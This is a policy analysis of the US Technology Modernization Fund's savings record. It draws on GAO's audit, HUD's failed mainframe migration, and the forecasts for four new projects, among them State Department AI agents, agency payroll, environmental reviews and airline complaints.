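The Department of Transportation can probably keep its promise, because six employees could spend ten minutes on every complaint and the office's analysts already read complaints. The analysts should read the passenger's full account when a mistake could prevent an investigation, but they could handle a likely duplicate in less than a minute.

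State needs a different kind of human review for each kind of agent. Ritualo, its acting AI chief, said at an event in April that employees would be responsible for the results of their agents' actions, FedScoop reported. For a leave slip, the employee who requested it is the best reviewer, because only that employee knows which dates are right, and checking them takes seconds. But employees can't reasonably be responsible for what an agent does in systems they can't see, so the department has to supervise that part itself. When someone asks for a new password, a different person has to approve the request, because the one asking may be an attacker.

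## Whether the promised savings can be expected

The savings promised for the four new projects are forecasts, and most of the fund's earlier forecasts have yet to come true. In its July 2026 audit, GAO found that TMF projects had saved about $13.5 million by June 2025, while agencies expected them to save about $1.06 billion eventually.

### How GAO counted

GAO asked the agencies how they had estimated their savings, read the supporting documents and checked the figures against the fund's for obvious errors. It did not measure the savings itself, so its results depend on the accuracy of the agencies' accounts. It counted only cost savings, which OMB defines as reductions in actual spending below the projected level.

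Agencies expected savings from 24 of the 68 unclassified projects, and 11 of those had achieved some. They had canceled seven others and had never expected the remaining 37 to save money.

The June 2025 figures were the latest GAO had, but they are now almost 18 months old. Some projects have probably saved a good deal since then. At least one more has ended badly. AmeriCorps, the national service agency, told GAO that it had terminated its $14 million grants system in December 2025 without saving any money.

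### How much of the gap is timing

GAO called the small total "not unexpected" because 21 of the 24 projects, with 98.3% of the expected savings, plan to finish saving in fiscal year 2027 (which began on 1 October 2026) or later. Twelve of the 21, with about $763 million of the expected savings, don't plan to finish until 2030 or later.

But a project that finishes saving in 2031 may have been due to start saving in 2024. Only eight projects, with about $129 million in expected savings, planned to start saving in fiscal 2026 or later. The others account for roughly $930 million and should have started by September 2025, but by that June savings had reached about 1.5% of that amount. Some of these projects may have been due to start between July and September, and savings often grow as an agency shuts down more of its old equipment. Even so, timing explains less of the gap than the 98.3% figure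 suggests.

The total has also gone down, which shows that a saving an agency reports after one year is provisional. In its previous audit, GAO reported that eight projects had saved $14.8 million by February 2023. More than two years later, 11 projects had saved $13.5 million. About $12 million of the earlier amount was no longer counted, including $7.4 million from the housing department and $3.6 million from a security project at the Education Department. GAO had listed the security project's further benefits as cost avoidance in 2023, so the department may have reclassified the $3.6 million as well.

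### The completed projects

GAO could judge six completed projects that were expected to save money and had at least a full year to do so. It treated a shortfall of 10% or more as a miss.

| Project | Expected ($ million) | Saved by June 2025 ($ million) | GAO's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development: mainframe migration | 48.16 | 0 | Not on track |
| Labor: labor certificates | 6.51 | 1.57 | On track |
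| Agriculture: specialty crops system | 5.16 | 3.59 | Missed |
| GSA: application modernization | 1.26 | 0.56 | Missed |
| Agriculture: cloud adoption | 0.94 | 0.57 | Missed |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID): network security | 0.14 | 0.14 | Met |
| Total | 62.16 | 6.43 | Two of six met or on track |

(The individual amounts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Together, the six projects have produced about a tenth of the promised savings. Labor still expects savings through fiscal 2029, and if it reaches its target, the total will rise to $11.4 million, or 18% of the promised amount. The fund invested $38.5 million in these projects.

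Most of the shortfall comes from the housing department. If Labor reaches its target, the other five projects will achieve a respectable share of their combined forecast, about 81%. But the only project that has already met its target was forecast to save just $135,299.

Labor's rating is also weaker than it looks, because GAO rates a project as on track if it came close to its target in its first full year. In 2023, GAO reported that Labor had saved $1.8 million in the project's first full year, against a forecast of $1.9 million. By June 2025, more than four years after completion, the department's total savings were only $1.6 million. It would now have to save more than $1 million a year until September 2029, which seems unlikely.

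The three smaller shortfalls have ordinary causes. GSA and the specialty crops team each dropped part of the planned work, and the smaller systems saved less. Agriculture's cloud project saved money early on, but the savings didn't recur. The department cut the project's scope in 2019 and lowered the expected savings by $14.6 million, so the project has achieved 61% of the reduced target shown in the table but less than 4% of the original forecast.

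The table leaves out one large forecast that an agency withdrew, so it is not counted as a miss. Customs and Border Protection finished its new collections system in 2022 and in 2023 still expected to save $51.6 million, but the 2026 audit lists the project among completed ones that expected no savings. Customs had planned to use the money freed from its mainframe contract for cloud bills and further migration, which may be why it stopped counting that money as savings. The agency did shut the mainframe down, so the benefit could still be real.

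Six projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. As a rough guide, the median project saves between half and two-thirds of the forecast amount, depending on how the Labor Department's project ends. There is also a real chance that a project will save nothing.

### The housing department's mainframe

The worst result matters most for the new payroll project because the two projects are so similar. In 2018 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began moving five business systems from a Unisys mainframe to the cloud and converting their code from COBOL to Java. About 30,000 people used these systems, which supported more than 100 grant, subsidy and loan programs.

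HUD was the first agency to repay any money to the fund, according to Federal News Network's *HUD pays back Tech Modernization Fund after seeing return on investment*. Kathleen Cheeseman, a manager on the project, said most of the repayment would come in the year HUD turned off the mainframe, when it would "really start saving money". HUD later told Federal News Network that its estimated savings of $8 million a year would come mainly from no longer paying for the mainframe's hardware, software and labor. Six years at that rate gives the $48 million forecast.

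GAO reported in 2023 that HUD had saved $7.4 million in the first year, close enough to $8 million to count as on track. But in March 2026, HUD officials told GAO that the project had saved nothing compared with earlier costs and never would. Annual costs had fallen after HUD left the mainframe, but the move to the cloud and the transition had cost more than planned.

Both statements can be true. Suppose an old system costs $12 million a year and its replacement costs $8 million. After one year, the agency can report $4 million in savings. But if the move cost $24 million, the agency needs six years to break even, and it might never do so if cloud prices rise.

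In April 2026, a month after HUD officials stopped expecting any savings, the Technology Modernization Fund's web page *UNISYS mainframe migration* still listed savings of $8 million a year from the project. It also listed no cost overruns and full repayment of the $13.9 million. HUD had put extra money of its own into the project, which reduced what it needed from the fund. The fund could therefore recover all its money and record no overrun even though HUD as a whole saved nothing.

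The payroll project also has to move old COBOL programs off a mainframe, and it has far more customers to transfer. Its managers should therefore report the full cost of the move alongside any fall in the annual bill. A good first year wouldn't be enough to show that the project will deliver the promised savings.

### A forecast that depends on one network

Three projects account for about 80% of the $1.06 billion. Agriculture's network modernization alone accounts for $579 million, or 55%. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Network modernization*, the department had 17 networks that used different hardware and standards and were expensive to maintain, and it merged them into one.

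One network should cost less than 17, but the forecast is very ambitious. The fund put in $64 million, and the department expects to save about $9 for each of those dollars. By June 2025 it had saved $4 million. It would have to save about $92 million a year from then on to reach its target by the end of fiscal 2031.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had forecast the second-largest savings, $210 million from a project on veterans' digital identities. In June 2026, it told GAO that it now expected $35 million, because it was still paying for identity-verification licenses that its earlier estimate had left out. GAO reported the change in a note but kept the old figure in its total.

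When FedScoop's *TMF-backed projects to bring $1B in cost savings in coming years* covered the audit, it pointed out that the expected savings exceeded everything the fund had invested in all 68 projects. With the new figure for Veterans Affairs, that is no longer true:

| | Expected savings |
|---|---|
| GAO's total | $1,060 million |
| With Veterans Affairs at $35 million | about $885 million |
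| Also without HUD's $48 million | about $836 million |
| Also with half the forecast for Agriculture's network | about $547 million |

The fund had invested about $1.03 billion. The third line assumes that GAO's total includes HUD's forecast, as it appears to. The last line is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on a single project. The fund's supporters can argue that it pays for itself only if it saves more than it invests. It can be worthwhile even if it doesn't, since more than half its projects have other aims.

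HUD underestimated the cost of moving, and Veterans Affairs failed to count something it would still have to buy. The State Department could repeat Veterans Affairs' mistake if its AI agents took over half the help desk's work but it kept paying the same contractors.

### GSA's objection

Edward Forst, the head of GSA, replied that GAO's method makes the fund look worse than it is. The savings total leaves out cost avoidance, which he described as "significant amounts of money that agencies did not have to spend", according to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little*. He said the projects also save time and improve security. GAO agreed that including cost avoidance would raise the total, but said the law requires it to report on cost savings.

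The payroll project could produce three kinds of benefit. If running payroll costs $40 million a year now and $30 million afterwards, the department saves $10 million a year. If the old system would have needed a $15 million repair in 2029, replacing it first avoids that cost. If payroll clerks spend fewer hours correcting errors, the department saves time, though it still pays the clerks.

Forst is right that a count of cost savings misses the $15 million repair that was avoided. But cost avoidance is easy to exaggerate and hard to check, because a repair that didn't happen has no actual cost to compare with the estimate. A cautious official might have budgeted $5 million for it, and an optimist about the new system might claim $30 million. The objection also doesn't apply to the projects that missed their targets, because those agencies had promised cost savings.

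Posilkin, the fund's acting director, uses a much broader measure. In August 2026, Posilkin said that TMF projects had saved 378 million hours and returned $12 billion in fiscal 2024 alone, Will reported. The $12 billion is almost 900 times what GAO found the projects had saved in seven years.

At 2,080 hours a year, the usual number for a full-time federal job, 378 million hours is the work of about 182,000 people, or one in 11 federal employees. Agencies would have noticed saving that much staff time, so most of the hours must belong to the public, such as people who no longer have to wait on the phone or mail in a form. The $12 billion return works out to about $32 per hour saved, so a large part of it may simply be a value placed on that time. That value may be fair, but saving a veteran an hour doesn't add money to an agency's budget.

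The Technology Modernization Fund doesn't always update its savings claims. In November 2025, its *Our impact* still credited a USAID customer-management system with saving 50,000 staff hours a year. GAO lists that project as canceled by June 2025, and USAID had stopped running its programs by July.

### What the four new projects promise

Three of the four new projects promise time. Only payroll promises to save money, and Will reports no amount beyond "millions".

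| Project | Promised benefit | Type of saving | Missing baseline | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's agents | Over 100,000 hours a year, worth about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the next | Time | Hours the help desk and policy teams spend on the same work now | Fewer staff hours per solved request, including time spent checking the agents |
| Environmental reviews | 1.8 million hours a year; 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time" | Time | Staff hours per review since the 2025 rule took effect | Fewer hours on similar applications, with no rise in missed harms |
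| Payroll | "Millions" of dollars and a lower risk of failure | Cost savings and cost avoidance | The full annual cost of the old system in a stated year | The old system switched off, and lower total spending after the cost of moving |
| Airline complaints | Trends found up to 80% faster, records requests answered up to 75% faster | Time | Typical times since the revised complaint form of February 2026 | Shorter typical times without more errors |

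If GAO audits these projects as it audited the earlier ones, it may count the three that promise to save time among those that expect no cost savings. It would then list their costs but not check whether they saved the promised hours. The fund could fill this gap by publishing each project's baseline now and its results every year.

For payroll, the estimated savings depend heavily on the baseline year. The IT Dashboard lists costs of $55.4 million for 2024 and $43.9 million for 2025 for what appears to be the old payroll system. If the new system cost $40 million a year, it would save about $15 million compared with 2024 but only about $4 million compared with 2025. The department should use 2025 as the baseline because the drop in costs came before the project began.

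### What an hour is worth

State's figures imply that each hour its agents save is worth up to $150 ($15 million divided by 100,000 hours). If the agents saved the same number of hours in the second year, that year's $20 million would imply up to $200 an hour.

The Technology Modernization Fund used a much lower rate for StateChat, valuing the nearly 2 million hours projected for 2026 at $94 million, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, a full-time job is worth about $98,000 a year. At $150 an hour, it would be worth $312,000, which is far too much for a help-desk employee.

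The two figures for the agents may not cover the same year, since the fund expects 100,000 hours "once fully operational" but $15 million in the first year. "More than" 100,000 hours could also mean far more, or the dollar figure could include time saved by employees who no longer have to wait for the help desk. At $47 an hour, the agents would have to save about 319,000 hours to be worth $15 million. If they save only 100,000 hours a year, that time is worth $4.7 million, and the project would take almost four years to recover its $17.3 million cost, not counting running costs.

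At the same rate, the 1.8 million hours the environmental platform is projected to save each year would be worth about $85 million. The $10 million project would then pay for itself in about six weeks, a return high enough to be a reason to check the estimate. The hours equal the work of about 865 full-time employees at 2,080 hours each.

### Why saved hours don't repay the fund

An agency repays the fund in dollars, so saved hours help it repay only if it then spends less on labor, for example by leaving a vacant job unfilled, buying fewer contractor hours or cutting overtime.

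If each project had to repay in full over five years, and each job was worth $98,000 a year, the three projects that promise time would need to cut spending by roughly these amounts:

| Project | Annual repayment | Equivalent in full-time jobs | Hours promised, in full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's agents | $3.5 million | 35 | 48 |
| Environmental reviews | $2 million | 20 | 865 |
| Airline complaints | $0.8 million | 8 | Not stated |

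State would have to turn almost three-quarters of the promised hours into lower spending. That will be difficult because the hours will be spread over many people. Saving a thousand policy officers 20 minutes a day each adds up to a lot of time but doesn't make any of them unnecessary. Savings are more likely at the help desk, particularly if contractors do some of the work and the department can buy fewer of their hours.

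The Agriculture Department has much more room for error. It could repay the fund by turning just over 2% of the promised hours into savings, so the project could pay for itself even if the forecast is far too optimistic. But if many of the relevant employees have already left, the money for their salaries may be gone from the budget too.

The Transportation Department almost certainly can't repay the fund by cutting staff, because its complaint analysts are supposed to spend the saved time on enforcement. It will have to find about $760,000 a year somewhere else.

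The payroll project could produce savings, but most of them won't come until the old system is shut down, and repayments of about $10.5 million a year would probably start well before that. HUD arranged to make most of its repayments in the year it switched off its mainframe, and the Agriculture Department would be wise to ask for something similar. That would help only with the timing, since HUD repaid the full amount and still saved nothing.
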